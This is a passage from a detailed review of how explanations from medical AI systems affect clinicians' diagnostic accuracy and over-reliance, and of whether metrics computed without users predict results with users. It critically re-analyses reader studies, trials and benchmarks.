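Yun and colleagues' main analysis used a chi-square test, which assumes that readings are independent. Their 2,664 readings in each condition were not, because nine doctors each assessed the same 296 patients, so one careless doctor or one obscure bleed could affect many readings. When the researchers used a method that can account for repeated readings, the p-value for accuracy rose from below 0.0001 to 0.0075. The improvement was still significant, but a weaker one might not have been.

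A better analysis treats the readers as a sample of the clinicians who might use the software, and the cases as a sample of its future patients. Hillis and Schartz calculate how many cases five readers would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve between two types of heart scan. The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a random sick patient as more suspicious than a random healthy one.

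| What the analysis treats as a sample | Cases needed | Who the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | 213 | Similar readers and similar patients |
| Cases only | 126 | Similar patients, but only these five readers |
| Readers only | 166 | Similar readers, but only these patients |

With six readers, the number of cases in the first row falls to 170. With three, even 2,000 cases would not be enough, because extra scans can't show how much radiologists differ from one another. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers and preferably more. The cancer studies reviewed in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* had a median of 5.5 readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a recent study in Singapore, used 17 readers and 500 cases.

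The sample size calculation should start from the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Using the difference seen in a small pilot study is risky, because the true effect may be smaller and still important. For an explanation, the relevant difference is between showing clinicians the AI's output alone and showing it with the explanation. This difference is probably smaller than the effect of adding AI.

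The number of readings a study needs also depends heavily on the outcome it measures. In the invented example where the AI is right on 80 of the 100 cases, an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise in accuracy from 78 to 81 percent would require about 2,800 readings in each condition, if every reading were independent. Under the same assumption, detecting the fall in RSR from 0.75 to 0.50 would require only about 55 chances to resist wrong advice in each condition. Each clinician has 12 such chances per 100 cases, so five clinicians would provide 60. However, all five would see the same 20 AI errors, so the study would need more errors as well as more clinicians. A study too small to detect the gain in accuracy could still show that the explanations make clinicians easier to mislead.

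## What controlled studies with clinicians have found

In studies that tested an AI's output with and without an explanation, the output produced most of the improvement in clinicians' decisions. In three of these studies, clinicians worked first without AI, then with the output alone, and finally with the output and an explanation.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as thick branched lines, and outlined them on the image. In Nicolson and colleagues' study of fetal age, nine sonographers and a registrar assessed 65 ultrasound images. The explanation showed training images that the model treated as similar, with the matching areas highlighted. A review by Ud Din, Kemna and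 colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, includes a third study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans and the explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps.

| Study | Measure | No AI | Output alone | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
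| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Fetal age | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

The AI's output significantly improved performance in all three studies. Adding the explanation brought no significant further improvement in any of them, and it accounted for only 13 to 15 percent of each total gain. Even that share may be overstated, because participants always saw the explanation last, when they had the most practice. For the neurosurgeons, the extra 0.8 percentage points amounted to about seven more correct readings out of 875. Some of them changed their decisions after seeing the heatmaps, and 31 percent of those changes were wrong.

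These results don't prove that explanations have no effect, especially those from a study with ten participants. Nicolson and colleagues published each participant's change in error, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study was too small to rule out an improvement of four days, which would be worth having.

Individual results also varied widely around the average. With explanations, six of the ten clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One of those four stopped looking at the model's predictions, writing that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49 percent of images to 98 percent, and improved by 7.1 days. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so clinicians could improve by following it more often, whether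 or not the explanations made sense.

Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Afterwards, the clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved. A hospital could therefore let staff hide explanations they don't find helpful, but it would need a larger study to know whether staff judge this well. Results varied similarly in the melanoma study, where 52 clinicians improved when they saw explanations, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

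### Confidence and trust in the melanoma study

Although the explanations barely changed accuracy in the melanoma study, they raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent and their trust in the AI by 18 percent. Clinicians' agreement with the AI also rose slightly overall, from 77.1 to 79.5 percent, and from 63 to 68 percent when the AI was wrong. The second rise was not significant, but it gives no sign that the explanations helped clinicians notice errors.

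Chanda and colleagues expected clinicians to trust the AI more when its reasons matched their own. They compared the features each clinician had selected without AI with those in the AI's explanation, using only images where the two agreed on the diagnosis. The correlation between this overlap and trust was 0.087, which was statistically significant because there were 871 readings but accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in trust. Trust depended far more on whether the clinician agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.6 out of 10 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't.

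### What the brain haemorrhage trial compared

The trial by Gaube and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) seems to give a more favourable result. In it, 125 participants from ten countries, 50 radiologists and 75 novices (doctors from other fields and medical trainees), looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. The AI was wrong on 20 percent of the scans, and its explanation was an annotation on the scan. Each person read the scans under all three conditions in random order, so practice is less likely to account for the results than in the three studies above.

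*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the published trial, gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy with explained advice compared with no AI. At that ratio, a doctor who is right on 80 percent of scans without help would be right on about 88 percent with explained advice. The figure combines the effects of the AI's output and the annotation. It also covers only the scans on which the AI was right, where almost any advice should help. A hospital therefore can't use it to decide whether to switch on the annotations.

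Gaube and colleagues report that explaining AI advice with annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. Participants also rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than plain advice. With annotations, they were not significantly faster than without AI, probably because checking an annotation takes time (the difference was 1.8 seconds per scan, with a confidence interval from 3.8 seconds faster to 0.2 seconds slower).

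Gaube and colleagues' main conclusion is that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. This result may depend partly on how often the AI was wrong. It was right on 40 scans and wrong on 10, so doctors had four times as many chances to reject right advice as to follow wrong advice. A doctor who rejected 10 percent of the right advice and followed 30 percent of the wrong advice would make four mistakes by rejecting advice and three by following it. If the AI had been wrong on half the scans, the same rates would have produced 2.5 and 7.5 mistakes. The warning about under-reliance still seems sound for software that is usually right.

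### When explanations make people follow the AI

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested explanations on a much larger group in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; later version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They answered both with and without help from an AI that was right on ten images and wrong on two. All groups saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and all but one also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale written by a language model.

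| What people saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped people most when the AI was right also hurt them most when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. When the AI was right, people with written rationales also did better than those with heatmaps or similar images, even if dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. By these figures, a written rationale is better than a prediction alone only if the AI is right more than 58 percent of the time.

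In most of these studies the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so even telling them to accept every output might have raised their average accuracy.

### Are clinicians harder to mislead?

In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images, without a list to choose from. Their first-choice accuracy was 11.5 percent without AI and rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. When the AI was wrong, its advice changed their accuracy by about 0 to 2 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to AI errors because they rely on their own expertise.

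That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because physicians who are right on about one case in nine have little accuracy to lose. If a physician drops her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has followed bad advice, but her score on that case is still zero. To measure resistance to the AI's errors, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted its wrong diagnosis.

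Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, meaning those who were never right when the AI was wrong. The physicians saw only two or three wrong predictions each. At 11.5 percent accuracy, roughly three quarters of physicians who ignored the AI would get all of those cases wrong and count as deferential. The same problem weakens a comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task. More of the students counted as deferential, but people who know less about skin disease will fit the definition more often even if they never follow the AI.

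The written rationale helped physicians least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction and confidence alone. In the preprint, this 8.1-point difference was not significant. The confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better, and only about 38 physicians saw each type of explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) nevertheless reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation.

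The rationales did have one possible benefit, which was to make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written rationales. This could matter more in a clinic than a few points of accuracy, because a physician who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist.

Results differ between studies on who benefits most. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that annotations made 117 non-radiologists more accurate but did not significantly improve the accuracy of 106 radiologists. The radiologists were already right on most cases, and the analysis covered only six, so an improvement would have been hard to detect. In the melanoma study, by contrast, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained slightly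 more from explanations. The group with the largest drop in accuracy rarely used dermoscopy.

These results may conflict because the explanations required different knowledge. An annotation on an X-ray points to something that a non-radiologist might have missed but can recognise once she looks. The melanoma explanations used specialist terms, and a doctor who has rarely seen "pseudopods" at the edge of a mole can't easily check whether they are there. Evaluators should therefore test an explanation on the least experienced people who will use it as well as on specialists.

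### Which type of explanation works best

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats of written explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The standard advice gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short reason for each, and the third explained one diagnosis step by step.

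| | Standard | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Wrong diagnoses followed, where the explanation was also wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Radiologists' accuracy on cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format | 89.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |

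The step-by-step group did best, 7.2 points ahead of the group with standard advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. But the AI was also five points more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists in that group received better diagnoses, which could explain much of their lead.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from the effect of the AI's accuracy. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI was right. When they kept only the cases where the AI's diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, and the group with five diagnoses scored slightly higher. Spitzer and colleagues object that this check removes the cases where AI support made the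 largest difference. That is true, but the groups received advice of different quality in those cases, so they can't show the effect of the format alone.

The claim about catching errors is also doubtful. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 80 percent of the time when the advice was a list of five diagnoses, compared with about 30 percent for either the step-by-step or the standard advice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. A hospital might still prefer a list because it resembles how doctors normally reason, but this result is a good reason to test it for over-reliance first. The result may differ with current language models, which are several generations newer than GPT-4.

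For medical images, Ud Din and colleagues argue that examples and clinical concepts help clinicians more than heatmaps do. Their plausible explanation is that a clinician has to compare a similar case with her patient to use it, but can glance at a heatmap and move on. In one study they reviewed, showing similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8 to 80.9 percent.

The evidence for this ranking is thin, though. The strongest study of example-based explanations that Ud Din and colleagues cite had 118 non-expert participants. It found that counterfactual images beat LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those measures don't show whether anyone made better decisions. Nicolson and colleagues' study also used examples, and the melanoma study used explanations that named clinical concepts, but neither study's explanations significantly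 improved accuracy. Among members of the public in Xu and colleagues' study, showing similar images did slightly more harm than showing heatmaps when the AI was wrong.

The evidence against heatmaps is somewhat stronger. In addition to the neurosurgeons' results, Ud Din and colleagues describe a crossover study in which heatmaps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice, alone or with numerical details. The researchers had designed these heatmaps by hand, so poor attribution methods can't explain this result.

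More detailed explanations can also hinder clinicians. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians saw explanations of increasing detail, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour and then a more elaborate map. Their diagnoses were less accurate than with the AI's output alone, and they found the explanations harder to understand.

### Timing and the AI's error rate

Researchers also disagree about when to show clinicians the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors more when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis.

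Xu and colleagues had half of their participants decide first and then see the AI's advice, while the other half saw the advice from the start and then reconsidered their decision with it hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both groups. Among physicians, it was 2 points higher for those who decided first, with a confidence interval from 5.0 points lower to 9.1 points higher. Seeing a written rationale first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 points, but with about 19 physicians in each condition, that is only about four people. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate these findings when they call them "clear evidence" for deciding first.

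The order could still matter on a ward, where nobody hides the advice and asks the doctor to think again. Each recommendation may also be right for different clinicians. Early advice can suggest a diagnosis that a doctor would never have considered, but it is riskier for a specialist who would have been right without it.

The AI's error rate can't explain most of the conflicts between these studies, because it was usually close to 20 percent (17 percent for the members of the public, about 21 percent for the primary care physicians and 20 percent in the haemorrhage trial). The rate does limit how far the results apply to other software. Based on the figures for members of the public, a written rationale would add about 4 points to the benefit of a plain prediction if the AI were wrong on 5 percent of images, and subtract about 1 point if it were wrong on half of them. Xu and colleagues didn't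 test either rate.

### How strong the imaging evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images. They rated only eight at low risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 31 at high risk, which adds up to 52, so they must have miscounted somewhere. Thirty-three of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians. The ratings depend heavily on sample size, because any study with fewer than ten clinicians counted as high risk, however well it was designed. This rule is blunt, since a careful interview study with eight radiologists could still find serious faults in an explanation.

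Ud Din and colleagues classify 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions as showing a positive effect, but that count is misleading as evidence that explanations help. It includes the neurosurgeon study because accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, although nearly all of that rise came before the neurosurgeons saw the heatmaps. Other studies in the count may have the same problem, so it's unclear how many of the 23 found a benefit from the explanation itself.

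The eight studies at low risk of bias give a less favourable picture. Most of them tell us about understanding, satisfaction or perceived usefulness. Ud Din and colleagues describe the effect on diagnoses for three:

| Clinicians | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Reader study, brain MRI | No significant gain from adding heatmaps |
| 28 clinicians | Breast cancer diagnosis | Lower accuracy with more detailed explanations |
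| 45 emergency physicians | Real care, chest X-rays for COVID-19 | AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps didn't change their diagnoses |

The emergency physicians worked with real patients, so their result is especially relevant to hospitals. But if they ignored the AI altogether, the study provides little evidence about the heatmaps. Another study of real care at three centres reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

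Only six studies explicitly measured whether explanations reduced the risk of following a wrong AI output. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians question the AI. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases instead of a heatmap. These designs are promising but far from proven, because the studies had only 10 and 16 clinicians.

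### Showing how reliable each output is

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that physicians mainly need software to show how likely a model's output is to be right, rather than explain how the model reached it. Their proposal includes calibrated confidence scores, relevant reference cases and warnings that a patient is unlike those in the model's training data.

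In an example with invented numbers, the sepsis alerts at the surgical patient's hospital are right 70 percent of the time overall. But surgery itself can raise lactate and speed up breathing, and only 20 of the 50 earlier alerts that the software finds for the most similar patients were right. The software could show the nurse that alerts for patients like this one have been right 40 percent of the time. She couldn't learn this from the list of factors, because high lactate and fast breathing would appear at the top whether or not the patient had sepsis.

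The 40 percent is an estimate from 50 earlier patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 to 54 percent. Using 500 patients would narrow the interval to about four points either side, but many of them would be less like this patient. Someone also has to decide what makes two patients similar, and the hospital must know which of the earlier alerts were right.

The main experimental evidence is a study of 272 people, which *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses to make a similar argument. The study compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Showing people the AI's performance on earlier cases like the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The participants didn't report understanding the system any better, so a questionnaire about understanding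 would have missed the benefit.

This is encouraging, but the study's abstract doesn't describe the participants as clinicians. The study also compared ways of communicating performance, so it doesn't show that reliability information works better than a heatmap or a list of factors. Cabitza and Parimbelli's article is a letter that makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment.

Results from the melanoma study suggest that showing clinicians a confidence score may not be enough to change how much they trust the AI. Their average trust was 6.95 out of 10 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Reference cases can also mislead people. In Xu and colleagues' study, the similar images always had the same diagnosis as the AI's prediction, so they could only support it. A display meant to show reliability would have to include similar cases that the AI got wrong.

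A fair test would randomly assign clinicians to see the AI's output alone, the output with an explanation, or the output with the AI's record on similar patients. It should measure how often clinicians reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice, because a nurse who reads that the AI's alerts are "right 40 percent of the time" might dismiss one for a patient who does have sepsis.

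## Whether metrics without users predict results with users

A hospital can calculate a deletion score for ten attribution methods with some computing time. To find out which of the ten helps its nurses, it needs ten groups of nurses, or one group that tries every method. If the score predicted the nurses' results, the hospital could run the calculation and skip most of the user studies. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) report in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* that some researchers hope metrics could partly replace user studies for this reason. User studies are already rare in medical imaging, where only 8 percent of the studies reviewed in *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* validated their explanations with people.

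### How to test the link

The usual test takes several attribution methods that explain the same model, ranks them once with a metric and once by how well people do with them, and compares the two rankings. Here is an invented example with five methods:

| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in a deletion test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by nurses' accuracy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

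Spearman's rank correlation is high, at 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, but two random orders of five methods agree at least this well one time in 15. With three methods, even perfect agreement happens by chance one time in six. A convincing study therefore needs many methods or must compare individual explanations instead.

Noise also limits how well a metric can appear to predict anything:

highest correlation to expect = √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the users' results)

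Reliability here is how well two repeats of the same measurement correlate. If it is 0.8 for the metric and 0.5 for the users' results, even a perfect underlying relation will show up as a correlation of about 0.63. Metrics can be unreliable in practice too. Kowsar and colleagues left a pneumonia dataset out of their benchmark because the metrics varied too much on it.

The evaluator must also choose which user result the metric should predict. Explanations can rank differently on people's ratings, people's ability to predict the model's output and the quality of people's decisions, and only decision quality measures usefulness.

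### An early test with faces

*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) directly compared measurements made with and without users. It tested three attribution methods on a model that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. The methods were plain gradients; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels; and guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive gradients.

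Each method ranked the pixels of ten faces, five angry and five happy. The researchers then showed 62 online participants part of each face, starting with 5 percent of the pixels, then 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, 26, 34, 45 and finally 60 percent. At every step, participants answered "angry", "happy" or "I don't know". Each person judged 300 images (ten faces, three methods and ten levels of masking). For the metric without users, the researchers gave the same masked faces to the model and measured how well it recognised the emotion.

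Participants recognised emotions most accurately with guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then, slightly behind, plain gradients. They were also least likely to answer "I don't know" with guided backpropagation. The methods differed most when about 15 percent of the pixels were visible. At 60 percent, everyone recognised the emotion with every method.

The model's results did not rank the three methods consistently. At most levels of masking the methods did not differ significantly, and at some levels plain gradients, which did worst with people, came first. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that metrics without users don't represent what matters to people.

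Part of the contrast may come from the amount of data. Each masked face got 62 human answers but only one model output, and ten faces are too few to separate methods with close scores. The masked faces were also unlike anything in the model's training data, which is the usual weakness of deletion tests.

One counterexample refutes the general claim that automated scores can substitute for user studies, but it doesn't show how often such scores fail. Three methods would have been too few to prove a link even if the rankings had matched. The task is also very different from hospital work. Nearly everyone can recognise a smile, and the participants judged the faces themselves, so the experiment measured whether the visible pixels were informative to a person, not whether anyone understood the model or noticed its mistakes.

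Guided backpropagation may have performed best for a reason unrelated to explaining the model. Kares and colleagues observe that its maps seem to highlight mostly edges, and the outline of a mouth is a good clue to a person's mood.

### Larger tests of heatmaps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six attribution methods with 1,150 online participants. People studied images with a model's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for new images without heatmaps. The researchers divided these participants' accuracy by that of people who had practised without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. One group saw an uninformative map that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture.

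| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two kinds of leaf | Photographs, half of them misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most when the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, a shortcut people can easily see once a map highlights it. On the photographs the model often misclassified, no method helped, and Grad-CAM did worse than the uninformative map.

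None of the faithfulness metrics predicted when a method would be useful. Scores for how complex a heatmap looks, or how hard it is to tell what the model uses in the highlighted area, better predicted when a method would not be useful. This makes sense for medicine, where a heatmap over the left lung may be faithful and still not show the radiologist whether the model used a shadow, a rib or a tube. Visual complexity could usefully be added to a set of metrics, but someone would need to test it on medical images first.

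Colin and colleagues also report that their tests cost about 50 dollars per method and task. When online volunteers are suitable participants, replacing them with a metric would save little money. Replacing radiologists would save more, but there is much less evidence about whether metrics predict how radiologists perform.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) measured how well people and an AI classified photographs together. Automated scores for the heatmaps correlated poorly with this joint performance. On a harder task, telling dog breeds apart, the heatmaps made the teams less accurate than the AI alone. Many participants succeeded even when a heatmap highlighted the wrong place, probably because they recognised the object anyway. A task that people can do without the explanation is a poor test of whether better explanations produce better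 results.

Kares and colleagues asked 166 graduates in information and communication technology to estimate how accurate an image classifier was. The mathematical metrics favoured guided backpropagation, but Grad-CAM improved people's estimates most, and trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the methods. An evaluator's choice of method would therefore have depended on the type of measurement. Some metrics were associated with how well people understood the classifier, but often in a direction that made little sense. If better scores on a metric go with worse understanding, developers who use it in place of user testing may make explanations worse for users by improving the score.

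### Counterfactuals and people's ratings

The evidence for counterfactuals is no better. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with 167 laypeople's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. The laypeople rated accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The metrics included how many features the counterfactual changes and how close it is to real records.

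Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one metric correlated significantly with the combined rating (r = 0.307), accounting for about 9 percent of the variation in ratings. This metric measures how much closer the altered record is to real examples of its new class than to those of any other class.

The relationship between metrics and ratings also varied by dataset. For mushrooms, users seemed to give higher ratings to counterfactuals that changed few features, and for obesity, to those that covered more of the features important to the model. For heart disease, the most clinical of the three datasets, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. In the example that Liedeker and colleagues present in detail, the best combination of metrics used three and accounted for only a third of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals. Adding more metrics made the predictions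 worse.

The heart disease result covers only 25 counterfactuals, and a sample that small can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Participants also agreed little with one another, which lowers the correlation any metric could reach.

The direction of the correlations is uncertain too. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number is a good rating, but Liedeker and colleagues interpret positive correlations as approval and don't mention reversing the scale. If they didn't reverse it, higher scores on the one metric with a significant correlation went with worse ratings, though the relation is weak either way.

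Ratings are a doubtful target for a metric. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase satisfaction whether or not they are correct. A metric that predicted satisfaction perfectly might mostly be predicting whether an explanation looks good.

### A metric that matched radiologists' assessments

The most encouraging result for automated metrics comes from *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), a study of brain MRI in the journal *Medical Image Analysis*. The researchers applied seven metrics to eight attribution methods, using several network architectures and scans from two large collections: UK Biobank and ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease. They then checked whether each metric favoured the heatmaps that best matched three kinds of clinical evidence:

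| Evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Voxel-based morphometry | Where the amount of tissue differs, point by point |
| Regional volumes | Which parts of the brain are larger or smaller |
| Radiologists' assessments | Whether experts consider the heatmap relevant |

Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with this evidence. Their scores often depended on the network's architecture as well as on the quality of the explanations, so a hospital that uses such a score to compare two vendors' heatmaps may really be comparing the networks. Only stability across training runs, which the researchers call robustness, consistently matched all three kinds of evidence.

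Luck is a possible explanation but probably not the main one. With eight methods, Spearman's correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. If seven worthless metrics were each tested once, independently, at least one would reach that threshold about 30 percent of the time. A single worthless metric would be much less likely to do well on three kinds of evidence.

A plausible reason for the result is that networks that start from different random weights should all learn the real differences between brains, while the noise in their heatmaps varies. A method whose heatmaps are consistent across networks therefore probably shows the real differences.

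By the same reasoning, stability can mislead. If patients with a disease move more in the scanner and blur their scans, every network could learn to use the blur, and a good attribution method would highlight it every time. The tissue measurements might not expose the error, because blur can distort them too. A method can also produce stable heatmaps whatever the model has learned, as XRAI probably did in the chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues.

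All three kinds of evidence concern plausibility, not faithfulness, and none measures whether a radiologist made a better decision. Matching experts' reasoning may not even increase trust much, since the two were barely related in the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues.

Researchers who develop brain imaging models should still measure stability across training runs, because few have done so. Of the 75 studies covered by *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, 62 did not test robustness, and only two compared different starting weights. A hospital that buys a finished model would have to ask the vendor for the stability results.

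The finding may not hold for chest X-rays or sepsis scores. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested methods on tasks that included artificial diseases in brain scans, and it suggests that the right method depends strongly on the type of data. The studies with online participants don't settle the question, because none of them compared stability across training runs with people's results.

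### Making explanations less faithful on purpose

Attribution methods differ in both how faithful they are and how their heatmaps look, so comparing methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only faithfulness. They generated wavy curves, each with a planted peak or valley that determined its class, and told 200 online participants that an AI had classified them. A coloured band marked the part that supposedly mattered. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

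For some groups, the researchers moved the band partly off the peak or valley. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Share of the band in the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

This is the best evidence that faithfulness matters to users. People did significantly worse with bands that were 70 or 55 percent correct than with fully correct ones, and nobody in those two groups predicted more than 75 percent of the classes correctly.

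Baer and colleagues describe the pattern as a threshold and conclude that not every difference in faithfulness affects understanding. They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Participants' accuracy hardly fell between 70 and 55 percent faithfulness because it was already close to chance. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better, so even a fairly small error in an explanation might lower accuracy. The threshold would also differ for another task. For example, a heatmap that is 30 percent off may still highlight the correct lung but miss a small nodule.

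Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct bands. A hospital therefore can't rely on staff ratings to detect unfaithful explanations and has to test faithfulness separately, even if it also plans a study with users.

### Which failures justify rejecting an explanation

Metrics without users are more useful for ruling out explanations than for choosing the best one. Suppose a hospital has ten candidate explanations, two of which would help its nurses, and it keeps the three that score highest on a metric unrelated to usefulness. The hospital has a 47 percent chance of discarding both useful explanations (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8). It would do better to reject only explanations with serious faults and test the rest with nurses to choose among them.

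| Result without users | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap hardly changes when random weights have ruined the model's accuracy | Reject | It doesn't depend on what the model learned |
| The method makes large errors on a model that people can read | Reject | It fails where the right answer is known |
| The explanation is no more faithful than another patient's, whichever filler the test uses | Reject | It reveals nothing specific about this patient |
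| The top factor often changes when the software explains the same output again | Fix or reject | Nurses would see different reasons for the same score |
| The explanation changes after retraining | Investigate | Equally accurate models can use different features |
| The heatmap rarely overlaps with experts' outlines | Investigate the model | The heatmap may have exposed a shortcut |
| The score is slightly lower than a rival's | Keep both | Small differences have not reliably predicted results with people |

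The case for the first rule comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In that paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmaps depended neither on the model nor on the data it had learned from. They consider such methods inadequate for debugging a model or explaining what it learned. A heatmap that traces edges might still help a radiologist see an outline, but the vendor should then sell it as an image filter rather than an explanation of the model.

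An explanation that passes all these tests may still not help its users. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some participants scored close to chance even with fully correct explanations, and most couldn't describe the pattern that determined the answers. No measure of faithfulness could have predicted which people would struggle. *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI* reports on a 2026 article in which radiology researchers list three requirements for a clinically useful explanation. It must be technically robust, suit its users and fit the clinical task. The last two are hard to establish without involving the users.

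A metric can replace some user studies once a study has linked it to results for the same kind of explanation, users and task. Suppose a hospital finds that its nurses handle sepsis alerts well when the list explaining the alert covers at least 80 percent of the total contributions, and badly when it covers less. The hospital could then use that threshold to check small software updates without repeating the study. If the vendor replaced the list with a written rationale, the threshold would no longer apply.

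## Evaluating written explanations from language models

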